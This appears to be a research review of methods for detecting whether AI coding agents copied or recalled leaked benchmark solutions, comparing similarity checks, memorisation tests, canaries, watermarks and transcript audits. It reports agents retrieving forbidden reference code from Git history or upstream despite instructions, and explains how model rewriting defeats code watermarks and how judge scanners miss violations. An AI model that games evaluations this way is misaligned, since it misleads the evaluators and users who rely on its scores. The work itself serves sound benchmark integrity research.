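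An audit of an earlier version of the benchmark also found that in 6% of runs, the agent copied from the records of other agents that had worked on the same machine. Comparison with the reference is not designed to catch this kind of copying. If the other agents had written something quite different from the published documentation, the copy would differ from it too. To find such cases, an evaluator has to compare submissions with each other as well as with the reference.

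### The checks compared

| Check | What it compares | Threshold | Known errors | Edits it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench script | Every hunk of the reference patch | Alert if over 20% of an entry's patches match | Not measured | Any changed token outside a comment line |
| DiffBLEU, from Shen and colleagues | Patch tokens and related code structure | 0.75 | No false positives and 1.1% false omissions, judged by similarity only | Renaming in short patches, different algorithms |
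| Line and text similarity, from Raghavendra and colleagues | Added lines and raw patch text | None | Not measured | Renaming, splitting or joining lines |
| Dolos, as used by Chan and colleagues | Runs of tokens in whole files | 60% | Not measured | Code taken from a much longer file, frequent small edits |
| Containment, from Brilliantov and colleagues | Tokens of the smaller file, and the longest shared run | 95th percentile of human pairs, for both measures | Not measured | Frequent small edits, reused strategies |
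| Overlap detector, from Liu and colleagues | Text of the documentation | No figure given | Every reviewed alert was false | Not measured |

Evaluators could fill many of the gaps in the fourth column with runs they already have. Cursor's auditor identified hundreds of transcripts in which an agent found the fix and reproduced it, and the DoGBench pilot has 26 runs in which an agent retrieved the published answer. After confirming which of these agents used what they found, an evaluator could run each check on their submissions and count how many it misses. These submissions would be real copies, including any changes the agents made. The measured false negative rate would still be somewhat too low if auditors are more likely to notice unaltered copies.

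## Can a match be told apart from coincidence or memorisation?

An agent's submission may closely match the reference solution because the agent used a leaked copy, because the model memorised the solution in training, or because the agent worked out the same fix independently. How strongly a match suggests a leaked copy depends on how often each of these would produce such a match.

### How much an alert proves

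Suppose a detector flags 80% of the submissions that derive from a leaked copy and 7% of those that don't. A copied submission is then 0.80/0.07, or about 11.4, times as likely to be flagged as an honest one. This number is the flag's likelihood ratio. To find the probability that a flagged submission is a copy, the evaluator also needs the odds of copying before the flag:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

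If 16% of runs copied, the odds before the flag are 16 to 84, or 0.19. Multiplying by 11.4 gives 2.18, which corresponds to a probability of 2.18/3.18, or about 69%. If only 1% copied, the same calculation gives about 10%. The counts per 1,000 runs show why:

| | 16% of runs copied | 1% of runs copied |
|---|---|---|
| Copies flagged | 128 of 160 | 8 of 10 |
| Honest submissions flagged | about 59 of 840 | about 69 of 990 |
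| Share of alerts that are right | 69% | 10% |

Published rates of retrieval vary even more than this. At the 0.4% rate that CAISI counted, fewer than 5% of this detector's alerts would be correct. Cursor's auditor found a fix taken from the web in 57% of transcripts, and at that rate about 94% of alerts would be correct.

A yes-or-no flag also discards information about how close the match is. Suppose that 40% of copies, but only 0.1% of honest submissions, are word-for-word identical to the reference. An identical submission then has a likelihood ratio of 400, so even if only 1% of runs copied, the probability that it is a copy is about 80%. The detector's other flags are much weaker evidence, with a ratio of about 5.8. An evaluator should therefore report how close a match is as well as whether it exceeded the threshold.

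These calculations treat all honest submissions alike, although some come from memory and others from independent work. To tell a leaked copy from memory, the evaluator needs a different ratio, which is the probability of the match if the agent looked up the fix divided by its probability if the model remembered it. If the model can reproduce the fix exactly, both probabilities are close to 1, and so is the ratio. An exact match then doesn't help the evaluator decide whether the fix was looked up or remembered, however good the detector is.

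### Matches that happen by chance

If a copied submission always matches the reference, the likelihood ratio of an exact match is 1/p, where p is the probability that an agent without a copy would write the same code. Each choice that the task leaves open lowers p. With ten independent choices between two equally common options, p is (1/2)¹⁰, and the ratio is about 1,000.

An exact match on a short fix is weak evidence of copying, because the programmer has few choices. In the version of `merge_intervals` that lacks its `else` branch, the surrounding code supplies all the names. The function also has to store the current interval before overwriting it, which determines the order of the two missing statements. A programmer can choose little beyond whether to assign `start` and `end` on one line or two. If half of programmers would use one line, an exact match only doubles the odds of copying.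 A match is even weaker evidence for the Django username fix, because the issue contains the answer.

Writing a long function involves many more choices, but they aren't all independent. Someone who calls one variable `next_start` will almost certainly call its partner `next_end`, so the second name adds hardly any evidence. Models also tend to make similar choices. In Sağlam and Schmid's tests, two programs that GPT-4 wrote for the same assignment were far more alike than two programs by students.

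*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) sets out three criteria for choosing code that can show whether a model has memorised it. The code should occur more than once in its own project, because models are more likely to memorise repeated code. It should occur in few other projects, which rules out common patterns such as null pointer checks. It should also be hard to predict from its context. The last two criteria also work for judging a submission. An odd constant that neither the issue nor the nearby code suggests meets both, while a standard error check meets neither.

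### What models remember

OpenAI tested whether models had memorised tasks in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question them. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, the description, the reference solution and the tests. It then had 15 turns to find out what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce from the task. A judge model rated every reply, a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest cases that OpenAI published. All three models reproduced the reference solution or exact details of the description for some tasks, but OpenAI doesn't say how many.

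The published examples show that memory can be partial. GPT-5.2 received part of the title of a Django issue about logging in without a username, and reproduced the line `if username is None or password is None`, which is followed by a `return`. OpenAI calls this the exact reference solution, but GPT-5.2 put the check before the code that looks for the username under another name, where it would reject some valid logins. The real fix puts the check after that code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and several lines of code from astropy word for word. The reference solution deletes those lines, so an agent working on the task would see them in the old file anyway.

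A model may also have memorised a solution's details from a source other than the fix. The tests for another Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had memorised from Django's release notes that the parameter was added in about version 4.1. A reviewer who saw only the submission could easily mistake that name for a sign of a leaked copy.

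Other researchers look for memorisation by comparing models' results on different benchmarks. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only an issue and the name of its project, and asked which file needed fixing. The best model was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but no model exceeded 53% on tasks from pandas and PyTorch, two equally public projects. The researchers also removed whole functions and asked models to write them again. In Claude 4 Opus's versions, 35% of five-token sequences matched the original on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18% on newer issues from the same projects. This second comparison is more convincing because it uses the same projects, although the model may have seen some of the newer fixes too.

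Differences between benchmarks can exaggerate such gaps. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, also had models find files from the issue text alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named every edited file for 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks but only 12% of tasks from another collection, BeetleBox. It named at least one edited file for 73% and 43% of tasks, respectively. The two measures would be equal if every fix edited a single file, so much of the fivefold gap on the first measure probably arises because BeetleBox fixes edit more files.

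Wu and colleagues instead estimate whether a fix was in a model's training data. They give the model the beginning of distinctive snippets from a project and count how often it supplies the missing word. If it succeeds on k of n snippets, the probability of doing at least that well by chance is

p-value = Σ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where P₀ is the success rate for a project the model has never seen, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i snippets from n. If P₀ is 0.1, a model would get two of 20 snippets right on average, and six or more only about 1% of the time. The formula assumes that the snippets are independent, so the researchers first remove those that closely resemble each other.

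A second step checks whether the fix was still in the project at the model's training cut-off. On three models with public training data, the method had a false positive rate below 10%. When Wu and colleagues removed the tasks it flagged from SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench, most models' success rates on medium-difficulty tasks fell by more than a fifth. The drop shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, so newer models seem to depend less on memory. But the method shows only that a model probably saw a fix, not that the model can reproduce it.

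### Cross-Context Verification

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, looks for memory by giving a model the same task several times in separate conversations. A model that remembers a fix should give the same answer each time, while one that works it out should vary. Song scores each task by

score = 0.5g + 0.3(1 − d) + 0.2(1 − s)

where g is the average closeness of the patches to the reference (a BLEU score), d is their variety (1 minus the average similarity between pairs), and s is the standard deviation of their closeness to the reference. Song treats a score of at least 0.6 as a sign of memorisation and one of at least 0.8 as a strong sign.

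Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine tasks from SWE-bench Verified five times each. For these scores, it received only the issue text, without the repository.

| Task | Closeness to reference | Variety | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-11451 (login without a username) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| django-11099 (username ending in a line break) | 0.911 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| astropy-7606 | 0.283 | 0.002 | 0.641 |
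| pytest-7571 | 0.414 | 0.581 | 0.529 |
| astropy-13236 (the deleted comment) | 0.297 | 0.451 | 0.509 |
| Four others | 0.093–0.394 | 0.557–0.714 | 0.368–0.457 |

The model produced a patch immediately on the first three tasks, but on the other six it began with an analysis and took about three times as long.

Song reports a perfect separation between memorised and reasoned solutions, but assigned the tasks to these two groups after seeing how the model behaved. Before the experiment, memorisation was suspected in the two Django tasks and astropy-13236. Two of the six other tasks scored higher than astropy-13236, so the score doesn't fully separate the original groups. Song argues that the suspicion about astropy-13236 was wrong for this model. This is plausible because the suspicion came from tests of the older Opus 4.5.

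The two highest scores are also for very short fixes. For django-11099, the prompt contained Grosse's proposed fix. A model that simply adopted it would likely produce five identical patches and have little to analyse before answering. When a task leaves little choice of fix, the score is close to 1 whether or not the model remembers the fix. To distinguish memorisation from an easy task, Song would need tasks with equally short fixes that the model couldn't have seen in training.

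The result for astropy-7606 suggests that the method could also detect memorised solutions that differ from the reference. The model gave almost the same answer five times, but it was unlike the reference. Song suggests that the model had memorised a different solution, perhaps from an online discussion. If so, comparing submissions only with the reference would miss this kind of recall.

### Whether recall counts as cheating

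Researchers disagree about how to regard a remembered solution. OpenAI compares it to students seeing the questions before an exam and treats the resulting scores as invalid. Song writes that contamination often results from how developers select training data rather than intentional gaming.

*MPC-Patch-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of repairs to software that computes on several parties' private data, argues that remembering a patch isn't enough to solve its tasks, partly because the patch must fit the exact version of the repository in the task. That reason is weak if the developers wrote the patch for that version. The benchmark's results are better evidence. Of the patches that passed the functional tests, 11% to 40% failed a security check that a faithful copy of the reference solution should pass. This suggests that models wrote many of the patches themselves, but it doesn't rule out recall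 in the rest.

Some benchmarks forbid only retrieval. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests whether stored records of earlier work help coding agents, tells agents to solve tasks by their own reasoning. They may use the network to run the software but not to search for the issue or the expected patch. An agent can follow this rule, but it can't remove what its model learned in training.

Evaluators need to distinguish retrieved solutions from memorised ones to accuse an agent of breaking a rule, but not to reject its score if they consider scores from either source invalid.

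### Sealed runs as a baseline

An agent in a properly sealed run can't retrieve the fix, but the model's memory is the same as in an open run. Comparing the two, and adding tasks that are newer than the model's training data, can separate the three explanations:

| Kind of run | Chance | Memory | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task, sealed | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Old task, sealed | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
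| Old task, open | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The last two rows can use the same tasks, so the difference between them measures retrieval fairly directly. The first row needs different tasks, which may have longer or less predictable fixes, so it gives only a rough estimate of how often solutions match by chance.

The baseline also has to use the same model. Solutions by people or other models show how often independent work resembles the reference, but not what this model has memorised. A threshold based on them could lead an evaluator to mistake a memorised solution for a retrieved one.

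For a single suspicious submission, the evaluator can rerun the task many times in a sealed environment. If 12 of 20 sealed runs produce the reference solution, an exact match in the open run has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.7, which is almost no evidence of retrieval. If none of the 20 do, the model's true match rate is probably below 14%, since a rate that high would produce no match in 20 runs only about 5% of the time. The ratio is then at least 7, if an agent with a copy would reproduce it exactly. Showing that the ratio is above 100 would take about 300 sealed runs without a match.

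Comparing whole benchmarks takes fewer runs per task. Suppose an agent matches the reference on 35 of 500 tasks in sealed runs and on 95 in open runs. Random variation in the difference would typically be about √(35 + 95), or 11 tasks, so the 60 extra matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. They make up 63% of the matches in the open runs, although the comparison can't identify which 60 they are. Like Cursor's comparison of scores, it can underestimate retrieval, because an agent may look up a fix that it would have reproduced anyway.

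The two sets of runs should differ only in access to copies. If an evaluator also removes ordinary documentation, agents may arrive at the developers' solution less often even if they never copied it. Giving the two sets different instructions, as GameLogicBench did, causes a similar problem.

### Tasks that the public fix no longer solves

Evaluators can also change a task so that the public fix is wrong. Suppose the task now requires `merge_intervals` to keep touching intervals separate, such as (1, 4) and (4, 6). Version A merges them, so an agent that submits A unchanged, from memory or from a copy, will fail the tests. An agent can still pass by reading A and changing `<=` to `<`.

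The evaluator has to check that the old fix fails the altered tests. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which measures how often models cheat when the tests contradict the task, used a language model to alter the tests of SWE-bench tasks. It then ran the original patches and empty patches against the altered tests and removed the tasks where either patch passed, which were 3.4% or 8.8% of the tasks, depending on the kind of alteration. To detect leaks, an evaluator would also rewrite the issue to match the altered tests, so that an honest agent could still succeed.

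Shen and colleagues altered tasks in a different way for PatchBench, which contains 213 security flaws from 32 C and C++ projects. They kept the flaw but changed the code around it:

1. They reversed the developers' patch, which gave them an edit that puts the flaw back.
2. They searched the project's history for the newest version in which this edit still worked. The program had to compile and crash on the known input, and the developers' patch had to stop the crash.
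3. They rewrote the code around the flaw without changing what it does. They renamed variables, changed the form of loops, swapped blocks and operands, and inserted distracting code. They also applied a random restructuring, such as moving a condition into a new function.
4. They prepared a new reference patch by hand for the altered code.

The old patch still works after the flaw is moved to a newer version, so the third step is meant to prevent an agent from using that patch verbatim. The table shows how many patches DiffBLEU, the paper's similarity score, flagged as close to the reference after that step.

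| Agent | SEC-bench, original tasks | PatchBench, altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 24.3% | 0.9% |

On 213 tasks, 1.4% is only three patches. Besides removing opportunities for memorisation, PatchBench includes only flaws whose fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report, which makes the right place to edit harder to find. Only 92 of SEC-bench's 300 tasks are like this. About 40% of the patches on PatchBench scored 0, which the researchers attribute to agents editing entirely different places from the reference patch. Some of the drop would therefore probably have occurred without any rewriting. Running the same agents on the same flaws before and after rewriting would give a cleaner comparison.

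A low score also doesn't show that an agent worked without the old patch. One SEC-bench flaw is in mruby, an interpreter for the Ruby programming language. Its compiler used the wrong limit when deciding whether to pack a function's arguments into an array. The resulting crash occurred in another part of the program, so it helps to know that the mistake is in the compiler. An agent that remembered or had read the old patch could find the equivalent condition in an altered version of the task and correct it in its own way. Different wording or structure could easily keep that patch's score below DiffBLEU's threshold. The researchers limit their claim to reproduced patches and don't try to rule out other effects of contamination.

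Rewriting code can also lower an agent's success rate simply because the new code looks strange. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) assumes that a model that can fix a bug should also be able to fix it in an equivalent program. It examines whether drops in success coincide with signs that the model knows the original. It also cites a study of neural repair models in which unnatural changes to the code caused many of the differences in output. A drop in success after rewriting is therefore weaker evidence of memorisation if the new code looks unlike code a programmer would write.

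Once the altered tasks are public, their solutions can leak too. Shen and colleagues point out that evaluators can apply the same method to newly discovered flaws.

### Canaries and planted markers

Evaluators can also mark the copies without changing the task. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing canaries in the test environment, which are random hidden values that an honest solver has no reason to see. If an agent outputs one, it must have reached something that was supposed to be off limits. A canary of 64 random bits has about 18 quintillion possible values, so a coincidental match is practically impossible, and evaluators can trust a match even if copying is very rare.

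Benchmark creators already put fixed canary strings in their files so that model developers can keep the files out of training data. A model trained on such a file may reproduce the string, so a fixed canary in an agent's output doesn't show whether it came from training or from a copy retrieved during the run. Using a new random value for every run removes this ambiguity, because no model has trained on that value.

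An agent can easily copy a solution without its canary, though. If the canary is in a comment above the solution, the agent may take only the code. A missing canary is therefore weak evidence that the agent didn't copy. The evaluator can make the marker harder to avoid by building it into the code, which is how watermarks work.

*Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (Choi, Gao and Duan, 2026) hides a 24-bit identifier in choices that don't affect what a program does. The naming style of each variable (such as `num_val` or `NumVal`) stores two bits. There are also eight pairs of equivalent expressions, such as `a < b` and `b > a`, and each choice between the two stores one bit. A secret key determines which bit of the identifier each choice represents. In longer files, several choices represent the same bit and the majority determines its value, so a few changes don't destroy the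 identifier.

The researchers intended this to trace code to the model that wrote it, but an evaluator could mark a planted solution the same way. They found no false positives in 1,750 unmarked Python files. The next table shows how often the identifier survived changes.

| Change to the marked code | Identifier recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4 variables renamed, smallest files | 98.4% |
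| 8 variables renamed, smallest files | 1.6% |
| 8 variables renamed, larger files with stronger error correction | 97.6% |
| Rewritten by GPT-3.5-turbo | 32.8% |
| Rewritten by Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.6% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4.1 | 0.0% |

The rewriting models received only a short request to refactor the code without changing its behaviour. GPT-3.5-turbo often left some names or structures unchanged, so more marks survived. The stronger models remade nearly all of the choices, and current models are stronger still.

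A solution must also be long enough to hold the mark. The smallest files in the test averaged 42 lines and 12 variables, while the average SWE-bench reference solution edits about 33 lines. An evaluator could shorten the mark, because ten random bits reduce the probability of an accidental match to about 1 in 1,000, but the two-line Django fix is too short to hold even ten bits.

In *RoCoMark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make marks survive rewriting by training a neural network on code that language models had rewritten. Their mark has only four bits. When half of the variables were randomly renamed, the detector scored a marked program above an unmarked one about 90% of the time. When five models, including GPT-5.5, rewrote the code, this fell to 74% on average, where guessing would give 50%.

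In one of these tests, the detector found 46.4% of the marks in rewritten code and wrongly reported a mark in 4.6% of unmarked programs. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 10, slightly lower than in the example at the beginning of this section. If 1% of runs copied, only about 9% of alerts would be right. The training preserved some evidence of copying but removed the near-certainty that makes a marker attractive.

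Results from other schemes look better partly because the rewriting was weaker. *SWaRL* (2026) reports that, after rewriting, a marked program still scored above an unmarked one 82% to 88% of the time on one set of tasks, but the rewriting models had only 3 and 7 billion parameters. *MATRIX* (2026) stores its mark in two separate parts of the code, so one can survive if a rewrite damages the other. It reports strong results against renaming and rule-based refactoring, but describes rewriting by a language model as more challenging. Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of rewriting model matters considerably, with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash destroying more marks than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

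Ordinary watermarks would probably be enough to detect the nearly verbatim copying that Cursor documented. Detecting a thorough rewrite calls for a marker in the program's behaviour. For example, an evaluator could plant a copy of version A that also merges intervals separated by a gap of 1, so (1, 4) and (5, 6) become (1, 6). A rewrite that kept the copy's behaviour would still merge these two intervals, even if the agent changed every name and used version D's algorithm. The evaluator would test the submission on this input separately from the official tests. Some honest programmers might also merge such intervals because they think of them as ranges of whole numbers, so the evaluator would need to check how often independent solutions do this. An agent that compared the copy carefully with the task could also notice the difference and remove it.

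A planted marker can reveal copying only from the copy that contains it. If an agent copies from the project's GitHub page instead, its submission won't have the marker. Leaving a marked solution in the environment also makes copying easier than in a clean environment. The measured copying rate therefore shows how readily an agent uses a solution it finds, and may be higher than the rate in ordinary runs.

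## Does the transcript show what the submitted code hides?

The transcript records the agent's messages, its commands and what those commands returned, so it often contains the leaked copy exactly as the agent found it, even if the agent changed every line before submitting. If two agents submit an identical version D of the interval function but only one of them has read version A, the transcripts can show which one.

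The transcript also gives the order of events. An agent that opens the developers' fix and then starts editing may have used it, while one that opens it only after finishing, and then changes nothing, did not. Most cases fall between these, so auditors usually find it easier to establish that the agent saw the fix than that its code came from it.

### The SusVibes audit

Wang and colleagues audited transcripts from SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from 100 Python repositories. In each task, the agent must write a feature whose code the benchmark's creators removed, and avoid introducing a security flaw that the task doesn't mention. The researchers left the Git history in place and the network open, but told the agents not to retrieve the reference implementation. They counted a run as retrieval if the agent viewed that implementation, or something directly derived from it, by any route.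 They didn't count reading the current files, installing the project's declared dependencies or reading the functional tests.

The audit had two stages. A program first searched every command for four kinds of action:

- reading any version of the code other than the current commit
- fetching anything from a code host
- installing a specific version of a package
- reading from installed packages or vendored code

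These rules are deliberately broad, and they flagged about a quarter of the runs. They excluded commands that list only commit hashes and titles, since an agent learns little from such a list until it opens a commit.

A judge model then read each flagged transcript and decided whether the agent had obtained the reference implementation and, if so, how. It had to cite the steps that supported its verdict, so a person can check the verdict by reading a few commands instead of the whole run.

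The audit covered 5,174 runs by 26 combinations of agent software and model. It found retrieval in 16% of the runs, and in up to 40% for one model, even though the instructions forbade it. Most of the retrieved code came from the Git history.

The rules flagged about 1,300 runs, and the judge confirmed about 830 of them. If the judge was right, an evaluator who relied on the rules alone would have wrongly accused agents in more than a third of the flagged runs. But the judge did not read the other 3,900 or so transcripts. If agents had retrieved the solution by some unforeseen route in 2% of those, the true rate across all runs would be about 17.5%. Wang and colleagues give no error rate for either the rules or the judge.

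They also describe the judge's task in two ways. One description says the judge decides whether the agent "located and used" the reference implementation, but the detailed protocol requires only that the agent viewed it. It is therefore safest to treat the 16% as the rate at which agents viewed the implementation, whether or not they used it.

### NVIDIA's four categories

At NVIDIA, Ludwig and colleagues had judge models read every transcript, without a preliminary filter. They sorted shortcuts into four categories:

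- **Upstream:** getting code, discussions or packages from the original project over the network.
- **Local Git:** searching the repository on disk for later commits. Agents were free to look at earlier ones.
- **Memory:** acting on what the agent claimed to remember of the original code, for example by writing it into a file. Merely thinking about it didn't count.
- **Other:** anything else, such as searching the disk for a newer version of the project.

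Three judge models read each transcript and gave a verdict of "successful", "attempted" or "not attempted" for each category. The majority decided, and if all three disagreed, the verdict was "attempted". The judges were the same three models that the researchers tested as agents, so each model helped to judge its own runs, and all three may miss the same things.

The next table gives results for SWE-bench Multilingual as percentages of runs. Each row covers 300 tasks with three runs per task. "Attempted" includes successful attempts, and a run can succeed in more than one category.

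| Model and conditions | Attempted | Succeeded | Succeeded, upstream | Succeeded, memory | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, network on | 60.7 | 43.8 | 28.4 | 16.0 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, network off | 58.7 | 25.2 | 0 | 25.2 | 71.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, network on, originality instruction | 14.2 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 73.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, network on | 84.7 | 71.2 | 60.4 | 13.1 | 87.7 |
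| GLM-5.3-Flash, network off | 83.3 | 23.9 | 0 | 23.4 | 75.1 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, network on, originality instruction | 9.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 4.2 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, network on | 90.1 | 79.2 | 63.7 | 20.7 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, network off | 91.0 | 34.0 | 0 | 33.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, network on, originality instruction | 13.8 | 8.9 | 0 | 8.9 | 76.9 |

Turning off the network hardly changed how often agents tried to find the solution, but it stopped them from retrieving it from the original project. Nearly all the remaining successes came from solutions the models had memorised. No model found a solution in the local Git history, because the researchers had removed later commits from the images. The overall success rate therefore combines run-time retrieval with memorisation, so an evaluator interested only in leaked copies should use the upstream column.

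The judges also found that agents used memory more with the network off, presumably because they couldn't look up the fix. These verdicts depend on the agent writing that it remembers something, so the judges would probably miss a memorised fix that an agent reproduces without comment.

The originality instruction tells the agent to write its own solution from the current repository. It forbids the agent to consult the original project, later commits or installed packages, or to reproduce code from memory. It also warns that the evaluator will discard any solution that relies on outside help. When the agents had this instruction and an open network, the judges found no successful upstream retrieval in 2,700 runs, and the models' scores fell to roughly what they had been with the network off.

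The instruction worked much better than the ones Poolside and Wang et al. used. The wording, the models or both may explain the difference.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks, agents with the standard prompt and an open network tried shortcuts in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs but succeeded in 6.2% to 17.4%.

### Agreement with people is not a false negative rate

Ludwig and colleagues checked their judges against labels that two of the paper's authors gave to 400 of Qwen's transcripts. The judges agreed with the labels for 87.8% of the transcripts on whether the agent had attempted a shortcut, and for 82.3% on whether it had succeeded. An evaluator can't work out from these agreement rates how many successes the judges missed.

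We can work that out from the paper's breakdown. Each condition in the table has 100 transcripts, and the human labels are assumed to be correct.

| Condition | Agreement on success | Successes according to people | Missed by the judges | Wrongly reported by the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, network on | 93% | 88 | 2 (2%) | 5 |
| Standard prompt, network off | 70% | 24 | 12 (50%) | 18 |
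| Originality instruction, network on | 77% | 33 | 23 (70%) | 0 |
| Originality instruction, network off | 89% | 11 | 8 (73%) | 3 |
| All | 82.3% | 156 | 45 (29%) | 26 |

In the fourth condition, the judges agreed with people on 89% of transcripts but missed 8 of the 11 successes. A judge that cleared every transcript without reading any would also have reached 89%, because people found no success in 89 of the 100. When successes are rare, agreement can be high even if a detector misses most of them, because it counts correct clearances as well as correct flags.

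The misses also change the result for the originality instruction. With the network on, the judges counted 91 successes under the standard prompt and 10 with the instruction, while people counted 88 and 33. By the human counts, the instruction still prevented most of the successes, but fewer than by the judges' counts. The paper doesn't give the category of the missed cases. Many may involve memory, since remembering a solution, unlike downloading one, leaves no obvious command in the transcript.

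These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because the researchers favoured tasks whose outcomes differed between conditions. The two annotators also divided the tasks between them, so there is no way to tell how often they would have disagreed.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, did measure this. Two of them independently labelled 39 transcripts of passing runs and agreed in 87.2% of cases about whether the agent had earned its pass. But their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.25. It is defined as

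κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.25 with 87.2% agreement implies a chance agreement of about 83%. Both people used one label for most transcripts, so they would have agreed on most of them even if they had assigned labels at random in the same proportions.

In the researchers' automated audit, one judge model labels each passing run. If it accepts the run, a second judge tries to establish a violation. Otherwise, the second judge tests whether the evidence for a violation holds up. A different model decides when the two disagree. Two people also assigned each transcript one of three labels, and the audit matched them on all 31 transcripts where they chose the same label. That is encouraging, but the comparison leaves out the eight transcripts that people found hardest.

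Luo and colleagues applied this audit to 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, they found violations on 36 of 49 tasks for Claude Fable 5 but only 4 of 36 for Fable 5.1, and on 71 of 104 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol but none of 96 for GPT-6 Astra. Access to reference solutions, especially through Git history, was a common violation across the benchmarks. The newest models may well copy less, but the runs also differed in whether agents had access to the Git history and the network.

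### Tests with planted solutions

An evaluator can do without human labels by planting the solution, so that every run is a known case of exposure. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* while developing "scanners", judge models that are each instructed to look for one kind of flaw. For SWE-bench Verified, they put the reference solution into the agent's instructions and told the agent not to reveal that it had the solution. They removed those instructions from the transcript before the scanner read it.

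The planted solutions rarely left a clear trace. Agents often solved the task in the ordinary way, and some failed with their own solution even though they had the correct one. In other versions of the test, the researchers told agents to announce that they knew the answer or to search for it online. The scanners flagged nearly all of those runs, but the researchers considered those runs much less realistic.

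In the planted runs, the agent gets a copy by a route that the transcript doesn't record, so the scanner can detect exposure only from the agent's behaviour. An agent that ignores the copy behaves like one that never had it. Missing such a run is an error if the evaluator is looking for exposure to the copy, but not if they are looking for code derived from it.

Mohl and colleagues used the planted runs only for development, so their published detection rates don't include them. The rates come from 1,081 ordinary transcripts from several benchmarks, of which people checked 333. The researchers weighted the checked transcripts to represent the whole set. For the flaw they call "ground truth access", the results were:

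| Scanner | Violations caught | Clean transcripts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 16% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 5% | 62% |
| A flag from either model | 75% | 20% | 37% |

Even with both models, the scanners missed a quarter of the violations that human reviewers had confirmed. The true share may be higher, because the reviewers could see the scanners' output while checking, which may have influenced them. The researchers acknowledge that people also overlook violations in long transcripts.

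Ground truth access also covers more than copying. It includes tasks whose description gives away the fix, as Grosse's report did, and answers that a model has memorized. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding the benchmark. In a customer service simulation, GPT-5.4 treated a customer's reply about an order number as a leaked answer.

A scanner has to infer much less when an agent copies openly. On one Django task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the history, opened a later commit that fixed the same bug, and submitted an identical patch, including the explanatory comment. The GPT-5.4 scanner cited the message where the agent read the commit and the one where it made the edit.

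The catch rate also determines how many transcripts an evaluator has to check. If a share p of runs contain a violation, the scanner catches a share S of them, and people review every flag, the probability of finding no violation in n transcripts is

(1 − pS)ⁿ

If 5% of transcripts contain violations (p = 5%) and the scan catches half of them (S = 50%), the chance of confirming none drops below 5% at n = 119. An evaluator who scans 119 transcripts and confirms no violations can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 5%. If people read the transcripts and catch 80% of violations, 74 transcripts are enough.

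### Failing every run that reads the Git history

Some evaluators apply a fixed rule instead of making a judgement. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs*, the CodeArts Model Team (2026) forbids agents to use `git log`, which lists commits, and `git show`, which displays one. The team disables these commands where the agent's software allows this. Otherwise, it searches the transcript after the run and marks a successful run as failed if either command appears.

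The rule is easy to apply, and everyone who applies it gets the same result. But programmers constantly use these commands to find out when a bug appeared or why somebody wrote a line a certain way. In the bluemonday case, where an agent followed an earlier commit almost line for line, Le and colleagues call the search "a perfectly reasonable strategy" and say a developer would have done the same. They blame the benchmark for supplying the history, and their standard set-up replaces that history with a single commit.

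The CodeArts team doesn't report how many runs the rule voided or how many of those had opened a fix. As a hypothetical example, an agent that honestly solves 350 of 500 tasks but runs `git log` on 70 of those would lose 70 passes, and its score would drop from 70% to 56%. An equally able agent that doesn't read the history would keep all 350.

The rule can also miss copying, because an agent can restore a file from a later commit with `git checkout`. Other audits draw the line elsewhere:

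| What the agent did | CodeArts team | Ludwig and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed earlier commits with `git log` | Run fails | Allowed | Not flagged |
| Opened an earlier commit with `git show` | Run fails | Allowed | Flagged, then judged |
| Opened a later commit with `git show` | Run fails | Shortcut | Flagged, then judged |
| Restored a file from a later commit with `git checkout` | Not covered | Shortcut | Flagged, then judged |

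The two research groups have good reason to treat earlier commits differently. The fix for a SWE-bench task is in a later commit, but the creators of SusVibes removed working code, so its earlier commits contain the answer.

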